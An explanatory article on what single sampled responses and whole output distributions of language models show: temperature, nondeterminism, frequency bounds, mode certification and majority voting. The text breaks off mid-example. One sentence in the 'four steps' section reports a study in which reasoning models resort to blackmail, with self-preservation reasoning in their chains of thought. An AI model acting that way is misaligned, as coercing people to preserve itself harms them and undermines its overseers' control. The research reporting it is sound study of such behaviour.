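# What one sampled answer from a language model shows, and what its whole output distribution shows

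## What does it mean to call a response one draw from a distribution?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes by estimating which pieces of text are likely to come next and picking one of them at random. The same prompt can therefore produce different responses. A statistician would call each response a sample, or draw, from the model's output distribution, which is the set of all possible responses and the probability of each.

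People often quote single responses as evidence of what a model knows, how it would behave in an emergency, or whether it is honest. The strength of that evidence depends on how the model produced the response.

### From tokens to a whole response

Models handle text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In an example from Raschka (2026), 10,000 picks after the prompt "The capital of Germany is" would produce "Berlin" most of the time. After "The weather today is cold and", both "grey" and "overcast" are likely, so either could be picked.

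Each sampled token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next probabilities, so a chance choice early on can change the rest of the response. A philosophy paper, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), points out that because of this path dependence, a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions, with nothing in the context to explain the difference.

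The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each one conditional on the tokens before it. For a response $s$ made of tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_n$, and a prompt $x$, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, write it as

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}, x).$$

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks fast as the response gets longer. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about one in 38,000. Almost any long response has a tiny probability, so a tiny probability for one exact wording is not a sign of doubt about the content.

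### What the settings do to three answers

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and replies with a single token, which is "Canberra" with probability 0.6, "Sydney" with probability 0.3 and "Melbourne" with probability 0.1. A user who asks once has a 40% chance of getting a wrong answer.

The main setting that changes these odds is the temperature, $T$. It divides the logits before the softmax turns them into probabilities. With $z_i$ for the logit of token $i$ and $K$ for the size of the vocabulary, *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the formula as

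$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}.$$

This raises each original probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the three probabilities before rescaling, which widens the gap between the most likely option and the others, while a temperature of 2 takes their square roots, which narrows it.

A second setting, top-p or nucleus sampling, excludes the least likely tokens. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* defines it as limiting the choice to the tokens that make up the top share $p$ of the probability. With top-p at 0.8, "Canberra" covers only 0.6, so "Sydney" stays in too. "Melbourne" drops out, and the other two split its probability in proportion to their own. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of picking at random. The temperature formula is undefined at $T = 0$, so programs use greedy decoding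 when the temperature is set to zero.

| Setting | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All five rows come from the same network and the same question. Someone who reports that "the model gets this right 60% of the time" is describing only the top row. That row is arguably the most fundamental, since developers typically use the temperature parameter only when running a model, not when training it, but companies don't have to deploy a model at a temperature of 1.

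### Many wordings, one answer

The toy example simplifies by giving each answer a single wording. Real models can phrase the same answer in many ways. Kossen and colleagues use the capital of France as an example, where "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all mean the same thing. If we want to know what the model answers, we add up the probabilities of all the strings that share a meaning. This turns the output distribution into the answer distribution, and the most probable answer in it is the mode.

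The grouping can change which answer comes out on top. Suppose that the 0.6 for Canberra is spread over three wordings, and that the first word of each reply fixes the rest:

| Response | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.30 | Sydney |
| "Canberra" | 0.25 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.20 | Canberra |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | 0.15 | Canberra |
| "Melbourne" | 0.10 | Melbourne |

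The most probable answer is still Canberra, at 0.6, but the most probable string is now "Sydney", and greedy decoding would return it every time. Even a moderate cut in temperature, to 0.5, lowers the probability of the right answer, Canberra, from 0.60 to 0.56 and raises Sydney's from 0.30 to 0.40. The example is contrived, but it shows that a response at temperature zero need not be the model's most probable answer, though people often treat it as if it were.

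The distinction also matters when interpreting measurements of variety. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that two small models, gpt-4o-mini and llama3.1-8b, produced a new text on almost every run at a temperature of 0.7. This measure counts distinct strings, so a model could score just as high by giving the same answer in different words each time.

Nobody can compute the answer distribution exactly for ordinary prose, because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. Researchers instead estimate it from a small number of draws, often ten. They then group the draws by meaning, which has its own difficulties.

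### Why temperature zero does not settle the matter

With greedy decoding, the same prompt should give the same text every time. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) adds "at least theoretically", and the output of models that companies host on their own servers does vary.

Rounding is part of the reason. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. In September 2025, Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines argued on the company's research blog, *Connectionism*, that outputs vary because a server processes requests in batches and the batch size changes with the load. A different batch size can change the order of additions, and so slightly change the logits. Where two tokens are nearly tied, that is enough to swap them, and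 the texts differ from that point on. Willison (2025) found this explanation convincing. It contradicts a common theory that graphics chips finish their parallel calculations in an unpredictable order and so round differently on each run.

The post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times, produced 80 different completions. After the team rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the result, every run produced the same completion. So a user's supposedly deterministic response can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

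The same variation affects sampling at higher temperatures, because the probabilities themselves shift slightly between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these shifts across several models, chips and batch sizes. The shifts were negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the choice between tokens is most open. For someone outside the company, server load is one more source of randomness, and the distribution they sample from includes its effects.

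### What an outside user cannot see or set

Much of the research on sampling assumes that the experimenter can choose the temperature and read the token probabilities, but this is often impossible with leading models in 2026. Developers who use OpenAI's GPT-6 models with reasoning on must remove temperature, top-p and the request for token probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, and they cannot turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets temperature or top-p to anything but the default. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results. Two later models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, accept the sampling parameters but ignore them, as the software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports from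 Google's migration guide.

Some models keep the older controls, such as GPT-6 Luna, which can run without reasoning. However, OpenAI has deprecated the seed, a number that developers could send to try to get the same random picks again, and it never promised more than a best effort. On the flagship models, a researcher can still send the same prompt many times, but the responses are draws at settings that the company chose, with no greedy response to compare them with.

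Hidden reasoning complicates the picture further. Before it answers, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought, a working-out in text that it also samples token by token. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, stress that such a model defines a distribution over many possible chains, so that studying a single one is inadequate. The probability of an answer $a$ is then a sum over every chain $r$ that might have come before it:

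$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid r, x).$$

Token probabilities are therefore less informative than they look, even when a company reveals them. Once a chain of thought has ended in "so the answer is Sydney", the model may give "Sydney" a probability near 1 in its final answer, even if most other chains would have led to "Canberra". Users usually can't read the chain either. By default, Claude Opus 5 returns empty reasoning blocks, with summaries available on request.

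Users may not see the whole prompt. A company that builds a product on a model can add a system prompt or developer message, instructions that the model should follow whatever the user writes. Two people who type the same question into two products can therefore give the model different prompts. Providers also change the default settings. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, the company lowered the default top-p for all its models from 0.999 to 0.99 in 2025. This trimmed the tail of every output distribution for users who had not set their own value.

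Watermarking is a newer source of uncertainty about whether repeated draws are independent. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced that text from future Claude models would carry a hidden statistical mark. By November, according to the *Claude Platform release notes*, Anthropic had extended the mark to some older models. In Raschka's account, a secret key and the preceding tokens together steer the pseudorandom choice of the next token. Anthropic says the method has no practical effect on quality or content. Whether two requests with an identical prompt still get independent picks depends on what else goes into the random choice, which a user cannot see.

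A language model has a separate output distribution for every combination of system prompt, question, earlier conversation and sampling settings. A response drawn from one of these distributions is direct evidence about that distribution only.

### Four steps of inference

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and gets the answer "Sydney". The user might want to draw any of four conclusions from this, and each needs an assumption that the response doesn't provide.

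1. *From the response to the distribution for this prompt.* The user concludes that "Sydney" has a fair probability under this prompt and these settings. This assumes that the response is an ordinary draw, and that nobody ran the prompt forty times and kept the funniest reply. It also assumes that the prompt on show is the whole prompt. With several responses the user must assume as well that the draws are independent and that the provider changed nothing in between; a count of answers then puts limits on the probability.

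2. *From that distribution to the model's behaviour on other prompts.* The user expects "Sydney" again when the question comes in French or in the middle of a travel plan. Here the assumption is that the prompts already tried resemble the ones that matter. More draws from the same prompt cannot support it, however many there are. In the drift study, small changes to the prompt at temperature zero raised the share of distinct outputs from 0.24 to 0.57 for gpt-4o-mini and from 0.09 to 0.27 for llama3.1-8b. Both are small, older models, and the study counted texts rather than answers, but the result is a warning against treating one wording of a question as a stand-in for the rest.

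3. *From behaviour to what the model represents or intends.* "Sydney" might come from a wrong association stored in the network. It might be an unlucky pick by a model that strongly favours Canberra, or obedience to a hidden instruction to give wrong answers in a quiz game. To choose between these, the user needs a premise about what causes the output. Kossen and colleagues work from one such premise, that a model which knows an answer will give it consistently. To reason backwards, from consistency to knowledge, one must also assume that nothing else produces consistency. Stated reasons need similar care. When Macar and colleagues studied four open reasoning models in a scenario where the models resort to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation in the chain of thought turned out to have very little causal effect on the decision.

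4. *From the answer to whether it is true.* This step is separate from the other three. An atlas shows that Sydney is not the capital, whatever the model's probabilities or intentions. Without the atlas, the user has to assume that on questions of this kind the model's probabilities track accuracy. In the strict form of that assumption, called calibration, answers with a probability of 0.6 are right about 60% of the time. Kossen and colleagues offer calibration as one explanation of why checking samples against each other helps to detect errors. It is a claim about a whole set of questions, though, and it can hold on average while failing badly on a particular one. A model that gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.99 would repeat it in nearly every draw, and the capital would still be Canberra.

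## What does a single response establish, and what do more samples add?

Someone who quotes the model's reply "Sydney" might be making any of three claims about the model:

- *Possibility*: the model can give this answer to this prompt.
- *Frequency*: the model usually gives this answer.
- *Belief*: the model holds the view that the answer expresses.

One genuine response to the full prompt proves that the model can give that response, which is sometimes all anyone needs to know. If a medical chatbot recommends a lethal dose once, its developer knows it can do so, even if the next hundred replies are harmless. But a single response is very weak evidence of how often the model responds that way, and even weaker evidence of what it believes. More samples greatly improve the evidence about frequency, but they improve the evidence about belief only in special cases.

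### What a count of draws implies about frequency

Suppose that a model gives some answer with an unknown probability $p$, and that the draws are independent. Then $n$ draws all match that answer with probability $p^n$. The usual one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which this result would have had a 5% chance of happening:

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For a single draw, the lower bound on $p$, the probability that the model answers "Sydney", is 0.05. If $p$ were smaller, we would see this answer less than one time in twenty, so we set those values aside, but we can't rule out anything from 0.05 to 1. The model might reply "Sydney" almost every time, or only one time in fifteen. Ten matching draws raise the bound to 0.74.

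| Result | Bound on the answer's probability (95%, one-sided) |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | at least 0.05 |
| 7 of 10 | at least 0.39 |
| 9 of 10 | at least 0.61 |
| 10 of 10 | at least 0.74 |
| 0 of 10 | at most 0.26 |
| 0 of 100 | at most 0.03 |

Seven out of ten sounds like "usually", yet it is compatible with a probability well under one half.

The lower bounds also require someone to name the answer before drawing. Suppose a model picks a whole number between 1 and 1,000, each equally likely, and replies "617". Every number has a probability of 0.001, so a claim that the reply has a probability of at least 0.05 would be false whatever the reply was. If nobody named an answer in advance, the first draw can be used to set the answer, with only the later draws counted. Ten matching draws then give a lower bound of 0.72 instead of 0.74, and a single response gives no lower bound.

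The same arithmetic applies to behaviour that doesn't show up. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026), which builds a test discussed below, notes that an answer with probability $u$ stays unseen through $t$ independent draws with probability $(1-u)^t$. A behaviour with a 1% rate therefore has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 draws. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing it at least once needs 299 draws.

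The limits of a small sample matter most for rare and harmful outputs. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers would appear in a test of 100 draws only about 1% of the time. If the model answered the same prompt a million times, it would show the behaviour about 100 times. So if the behaviour doesn't appear in 100 draws, the test supports a rate below about 3% for that prompt and those settings, but not a rate of zero.

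### Independent draws with shared faults

All these figures assume independent draws. That is usually a fair assumption when a user sends the same prompt in separate requests, because the random picks behind one response don't influence the picks behind the next. Statisticians call such draws conditionally independent, given the model, the prompt and the settings.

More samples have limited value as evidence about the world because they all come from the same network, with the same training data and the same learned errors. Drawing more of them averages out chance variation but leaves any systematic error unchanged.

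In a hypothetical quiz, every question has two possible answers. On nine questions in ten, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.95. On the rest, it has learned a common misconception and gives the wrong answer with probability 0.95. A single response is then right 86% of the time. If ten responses to one question all agree, the shared answer is right 90% of the time, and the same is true if a thousand agree. The extra responses rule out an unlucky draw, but they don't show whether the model has a misconception about this question. By contrast, if ten human witnesses were each right 86% of the time, made their mistakes independently and all agreed, the odds in favour of their answer would be more than 70 million to one, assuming the two answers started out equally likely.

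Sometimes the draws aren't independent even given the prompt. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, list several ways this can happen. A program may branch many responses off one partly written chain of thought to save computing time, or generate responses in batches that reuse some of the same randomness. If ten responses all continue a chain that had already gone wrong, ten matching answers show where that chain tends to lead. They are poor evidence about what the model would answer if it started afresh, because all ten share a single draw of the chain's opening part.

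### How many draws it takes to find the mode

Often the exact probability of an answer matters less than which answer is most probable, called the mode. The obvious estimate of the mode is the most common answer in the sample. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) calculates how often this estimate differs from the true mode. The paper justifies the mode as the best guess "relative to the model", in the sense that it is the answer most likely to match the model's next response.

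Their bounds depend mainly on the gap $\delta$ between the probabilities of the top two answers. With $k$ possible answers and $n$ independent draws, the simplest one is

$$P(\text{most common answer} \neq \text{mode}) \le (k-1)\, e^{-n\delta^2/2}.$$

To keep the chance of error below $\varepsilon$, it is therefore enough to take

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\delta^2} \ln\frac{k-1}{\varepsilon}.$$

In the running example, Canberra has probability 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1, so the gap between the top two is 0.3. For a 5% chance of error, the formula gives 82 draws, which is cautious. A sharper bound in the same paper uses the probabilities themselves, not just the gap, and gives 57. The normal approximation suggests that about 25 would be enough.

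A near-tie takes far more draws to settle. If Canberra had 0.40, Sydney 0.38 and Melbourne 0.22, the simple formula would give more than 18,000 draws. The proof in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) suggests that this growth is not just an artefact of loose bounds. It shows that when two nearly tied answers are separated by a gap of $\Delta$, a vote with fewer than about $1/\Delta^2$ draws still has at least a fixed chance of picking the wrong one. Halving the gap means roughly four times as many draws.

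A researcher who draws ten responses and reports the most common answer may not have found the mode. The chance of finding it depends on the gap in probability between the model's top answer and the runner-up, which the researcher doesn't know. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found that the top answer stood out less clearly on harder problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems labelled by difficulty. Ten draws are therefore least likely to identify the model's most probable answer on hard questions.

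### When to stop drawing

Since nobody knows the gap between two answers in advance, nobody knows how many samples are needed to tell which is more likely. Drawing until an ordinary significance test shows one answer ahead is unreliable, because the test's 5% error rate applies to a single look at the data. Someone who tests after every draw and stops at the first significant result has many chances of getting a false positive. If the two answers are exactly tied, they are certain to get one eventually if they keep drawing.

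An anytime-valid test avoids the problem, and it can be understood as a bet. The tester starts with a fortune of 1 and stakes half of the current fortune on Canberra against Sydney at each draw. A "Canberra" multiplies the fortune by 1.5, a "Sydney" multiplies it by 0.5, and any other answer leaves it unchanged. If Canberra is no more probable than Sydney, the bet is fair or unfavorable, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the fortune ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every draw and stop as soon as the fortune reaches 20, which takes eight Canberras if there are no Sydneys and ten if there is one.

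Cordero-Encinar and Duncan built a stopping rule on this principle, the Martingale Majority Certificate. In its basic form, it simultaneously tests the leading answer against the runner-up and against all the remaining answers combined, and stops when both tests succeed. The probability that the returned answer differs from the mode is guaranteed to be at most $\varepsilon$, regardless of when the rule stops.

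Requiring an answer to beat all the others combined is demanding. On an open-ended question, a model may give its favourite answer 20% of the time and scatter the rest over hundreds of others. That favourite is the mode by a wide margin, but it is still less likely than the others combined. CITE, the method of Ota and colleagues, instead compares a target answer, named before sampling, with the strongest rival seen so far. Because a stronger rival may not have appeared yet, CITE also computes a lower bound on the target's probability and an upper bound on the probability of any unseen answer. It stops when the target has beaten the strongest rival seen and the target's lower bound is above the upper bound for unseen answers.

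An answer that never appears in twelve draws can be more likely than intuition suggests. At a 5% error level, the unseen bound still allows it a probability of about 0.35. The bound is this loose partly because it has to hold for every possible unseen answer and at every stopping time.

In a simulation designed to resemble a language model's answers, Ota and colleagues report that CITE certified the mode within 512 draws in 93% of runs, while the older Martingale Majority Certificate almost never did, even with 2,048. They also tested CITE on two open models. On emergency-room cases, where Qwen3-30B's answers were concentrated, it stopped after about twelve draws on average. On olympiad-style science problems, gpt-oss-20b gave around 250 distinct answers per problem, and CITE certified about twice as often as the older rule when both had up to 1,024 draws. When they made the runner-up the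 target to check for false alarms, the highest false-certification rate for any method was 5.2%, against a nominal 5%. CITE's developers ran these comparisons themselves, and no method certified the mode often in their simulated near-ties.

Naming the target in advance is inconvenient because the user typically doesn't yet know which answer to name. A separate pilot sample can supply one. A newer method called E-RWSC, from *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), instead runs a bet for every answer that appears and certifies the first to pass the threshold. It certifies that the answer has a probability above one half, which is a stronger property than being the mode. A second model scores the responses to set the size of the bets, so bad scores slow the test down but don't make it invalid. The paper reports higher accuracy than CITE with less computation,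 but E-RWSC can't certify the most probable answer when that answer's probability is only 20%.

These guarantees do not cover whether an answer is true. With a 95% certificate for "Sydney", a user may conclude that Sydney is the model's most probable answer under that prompt and those settings, which Ota and colleagues explicitly state is logically distinct from being correct. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) bounds how often a vote returns the wrong answer, and the bound shrinks exponentially with more draws. However, it holds only if the correct answer is already the model's most probable one, which nobody can check without knowing the correct answer. Voting accuracy also depends on how the errors are spread. In an example from Gui, Chen and Shen's *Which Answers Agree?* (2026), the same number of correct responses gives a voting accuracy of 20.5%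 if the wrong ones all agree and 97.8% if they all differ.

### One prompt or many

The samples so far have all been answers to one question. To learn how consistent a model is in general, someone also has to sample questions, and decide how to split a limited number of calls between new questions and repeats.

Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, studies questions with two possible answers. If the model answers "yes" with probability $p$, the chance that a new sample differs from its more likely answer is $\min\{p, 1-p\}$. If $k$ of $n$ samples are "yes", the estimate of this chance is $\min\{k/n, 1-k/n\}$. Averaging these estimates over $m$ prompts gives an estimate for the whole set.

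With one draw per prompt the estimate is always zero, because a single response can't disagree with itself. A few draws are still too flattering. For a model that is really tossing a coin, the true disagreement rate is 0.5, but ten draws give an average estimate of 0.38, since the minority answer in a small sample is by definition the smaller count. Nowak bounds the expected squared error by

$$\frac{1}{8m} + \frac{1}{\pi n} + \frac{1}{2mn}.$$

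The leading terms in the bound come from having too few prompts and from the bias of too few repeats, which makes results look better than they are. The bound is smallest when the number of prompts and the number of repeats per prompt both grow with the square root of the total number of calls. For 1,000 calls, that means about 20 prompts with 50 repeats each. Even then, the bound only guarantees a typical error below about 0.11, on a quantity that can't exceed 0.5.

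Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe instead recommend one draw per prompt, on as many prompts as possible. The two results are compatible because they concern different targets. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe use a pilot sample to identify the leading answer to each prompt, then score later draws +1 if they match it and −1 if they don't. Their target is the average score over all prompts. One draw per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of that average, so the bias in Nowak's estimate doesn't arise. More draws on the same prompt mostly repeat information about that prompt's difficulty.

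They measure the redundancy with the correlation $\rho$ between two scores from the same prompt. For estimating the average, $n$ draws on one prompt are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

draws on different prompts, and this can never exceed $1/\rho$. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, $\rho$ was about 0.48. A hundred draws on one problem are then worth about two draws on separate problems. The advice does change if each new prompt has a fixed cost. Counting a pilot of ten draws as such a cost, their formula gives about three scored draws per prompt.

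Treating a result about one problem as a result about a whole set of problems can produce a badly wrong claim. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the leading answer matched about 98% of later draws on average, so the mistake would matter little. On AIME the average was only about 43%, short of a majority. A test run separately on each problem still certified a majority for 24% of them, while a test that accumulated evidence across problems certified nothing. The per-problem certificates may well be right about their own problems, but it would be wrong to generalise from one of them to "this model settles on an answer to AIME problems". Drawing more responses to the same problem would only make that claim look better supported.

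### Whether the model holds what it says

Even when a model gives the same answer in most samples, it remains open whether the model believes it, because a stable answer can have several causes. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a model that was trained before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup and names France, the 2018 winners, as champions. A person who said this would be expressing a sincere but outdated belief. On the paper's account, the model is playing the part of a knowledgeable assistant from the standpoint of 2018, and it makes little sense to attribute a belief to it literally. Philosophers can dispute that, and more samples won't settle the dispute. In another of the paper's examples, however, a second sample does refute a claim about what a model has in mind.

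A chatbot's final reply in a game of twenty questions can look like a report of a choice made at the start, even if it made no such choice. The user asks the chatbot to think of an object without naming it, asks yes-or-no questions, and eventually gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues say that if the user regenerates this reply, the chatbot will sometimes name an entirely different object that also fits. This could not happen if it had fixed on one object at the start. The model had been producing answers consistent with the conversation so far, which left several objects open.

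If the revealed object varies across samples, nothing in the conversation had fixed it. Getting the same object every time would not show that it had been fixed, since a model that strongly favours "elephant" would name it each time without having chosen anything earlier. Shanahan and colleagues also note that the problem is easy to avoid by letting the chatbot write its choice in a monologue hidden from the user.

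The paper gives no counts, but later experiments do. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025 with a number game. The model had supposedly thought of a number from 1 to 10, and in separate conversations the researchers asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If the model had picked one number each time and answered honestly, the ten "yes" rates would add up to about 1. For eleven of the models the total was below 0.05, which means they answered "no" almost every time, although one of the ten numbers had to be right.

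A total near 1 turned out to mean little. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty, so the result for ten looks like a coincidence. A low total is also ambiguous, since a general bias towards "no" would produce one too.

A second experiment by Huang and colleagues is less convincing. GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects by size, weight and other properties. It contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average, and only 13.5% of runs reached the end without a contradiction. The researchers attribute this mainly to the lack of a fixed object. Yet when they told the model the object and the correct rankings at every step, the share of runs without a contradiction rose only to 27.5%. Most runs failed even when the model had nothing to remember, so much of the problem must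 have another cause.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, came closer to the regeneration test. They had a model host a game of Hangman, in which it should choose a secret word and reveal letters as the player guesses them. After four turns they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word. In each of five others they asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the game so far, and one of those five words was the one the model had revealed in the first branch. To pass, the model had to confirm that word and reject the other four. They ran a similar test in which the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness.

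They also argue that a model with access only to the public conversation can't do this reliably. Suppose the visible letters fit both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses "a". The right response depends on the secret word, but the conversation is the same in both cases, so the model's probabilities are also the same and can't be right for both words. This argument doesn't rule out a model that chooses "jazz" in every game, which would need no memory because its choice would follow from the rules alone. As with the elephant, consistent answers could come from a strong tendency to choose the same secret.

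In practice the habit wasn't strong enough. The researchers tested two sizes each of gpt-oss and Qwen3, with 50 runs per condition. When their hidden reasoning was deleted between turns, the models passed in 2% to 26% of runs. Some confirmed several words, some rejected every candidate including their own, and some revealed the secret during the game. Keeping the hidden reasoning from turn to turn raised the pass rate in Hangman to between 82% and 98%. Pass rates in the patient game improved less evenly, ranging from 16% to 82%.

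Whether a model has committed to an unstated choice depends partly on the software around it. A reasoning model may write down a secret word in its reasoning before its first reply, then lose it when the interface discards that reasoning. Baldelli and colleagues document this failure in the commercial interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, running the late-2025 models GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Sonnet 4.5. They based their patient game on how medical students practise diagnosis. A student could question such a model for several turns and receive a plausible diagnosis at the end, but could not tell from that one reply that the patient never had a particular illness.

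## When does voting over samples give a better answer?

In self-consistency, a program samples several responses to one question and returns the most common final answer. Given enough samples, this answer is right only if the model's most probable final answer is right. Voting therefore helps a lot on some questions and does harm on others, and the number of matching votes often doesn't show whether it has helped.

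### The algorithm

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method at Google. It has four steps:

1. Write a prompt that makes the model reason before it answers. For arithmetic, the researchers put eight worked examples ahead of the question.
2. Sample $m$ responses to that prompt at a temperature above zero, so that the chains of thought differ. They used 0.5 or 0.7.
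3. Extract the final answer from each response and set the reasoning aside.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

With $a_i$ for the answer in response $i$, the result is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a],$$

where the term $\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$ is 1 if response $i$ gives answer $a$ and 0 if it doesn't. The third step needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or option letters. Ten essays have no obvious majority.

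The original experiments sampled 40 chains per question and compared the vote with a single greedy response. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of a version of GPT-3 from 60.1% to 78.0%. A much weaker model, UL2-20B, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Five or ten chains gave most of the gain. These models are now obsolete, but the method has not changed. Wang and colleagues also suggested training models on the voted answers, and a later section covers the problems this raises.

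### Why many chains can beat one

In one of their examples, a rider on a 60-mile bicycle trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one sampled chain, it subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. In another, it placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20 and also got 25.

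Voting estimates an answer's total probability over every chain that leads to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model follows the faulty chain with probability 0.30 and each of four sound chains with probability 0.15, and makes various other errors the rest of the time. The faulty chain is twice as likely as any sound one, so picking the most probable chain would give 40. But the four sound chains together give 25 a probability of 0.60, so voting would give 25.

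Wang and colleagues hypothesized that voting works on reasoning problems because sound chains of reasoning end at the same answer, while faulty ones end at different answers. This is plausible for arithmetic, where there are many possible mistakes and most produce different numbers, but less so for a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer.

Voting also helps more when the chains differ. Google's LaMDA-137B answered 17.1% of GSM8K problems correctly with one greedy response. Voting over greedy responses to 40 orderings of the worked examples raised this to 19.2%. Voting over 40 sampled chains raised it to 27.7%.

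### The vote converges on the mode

As the number of independent draws grows, each answer's share of the sample approaches its probability, so the most probable answer, the mode, eventually takes the lead and keeps it. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves this. The winning answer's share also converges to the mode's probability. Both results hold whether or not the mode is correct.

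As more answers are sampled, the accuracy of voting over a set of questions approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct. Extra samples can't raise accuracy above that limit, which *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls a modal ceiling.

The chance that a vote is right depends heavily on how probability is spread over the wrong answers. In both cases below, the correct answer has probability 0.40. In the scattered case, four wrong answers have 0.15 each. In the concentrated case, one wrong answer has 0.50 and another has 0.10. The table gives the chance that the vote is right in each case, with ties broken at random and normal approximations used for the larger samples.

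| Draws | Scattered errors | Concentrated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 55% | 39% |
| 40 | about 96% | about 25% |
| 100 | about 99.9% | about 14% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | under 0.1% |

A single response is equally reliable in both cases, but as the number of samples grows, voting becomes almost certain to be right in one and almost certain to be wrong in the other. Accuracy in the concentrated case falls slowly because 0.40 and 0.50 are close. With five samples it drops by only one percentage point, which a small test would not detect.

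Gui and colleagues show that the voting rule and a count of every answer are enough to tell such cases apart and to determine how accurate voting is on the recorded responses.

In the scattered case, the right answer wins with well under half of the votes. This seems to be common in practice. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 responses to each MATH-500 problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. A single response was right about 27% of the time, and accuracy with voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 responses. The right answer had more than half of the probability on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the problems that voting got right were ones that the model usually got wrong in a single response.

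At least one of the 256 responses was correct on 88% of the problems. So on roughly 43% of the problems, the model produced the right answer but a wrong answer won the vote. A program that can check answers, for instance by running code against tests, can recover some of these right answers, so voting is for questions where no such check exists.

*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) reports that the accuracy at which voting settles also depends on the sampling temperature, since changing the temperature can change which answer is most likely.

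### When voting lowers accuracy on most questions

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting lowers accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The study drew 64 samples per question from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models without a separate reasoning mode, and compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample on each question. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but average accuracy across all questions rose from 0.342 to 0.369 for Qwen and from 0.273 to 0.313 for Llama.

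Both results can hold because the losses are many and small while the gains are few and large. Imagine ten questions:

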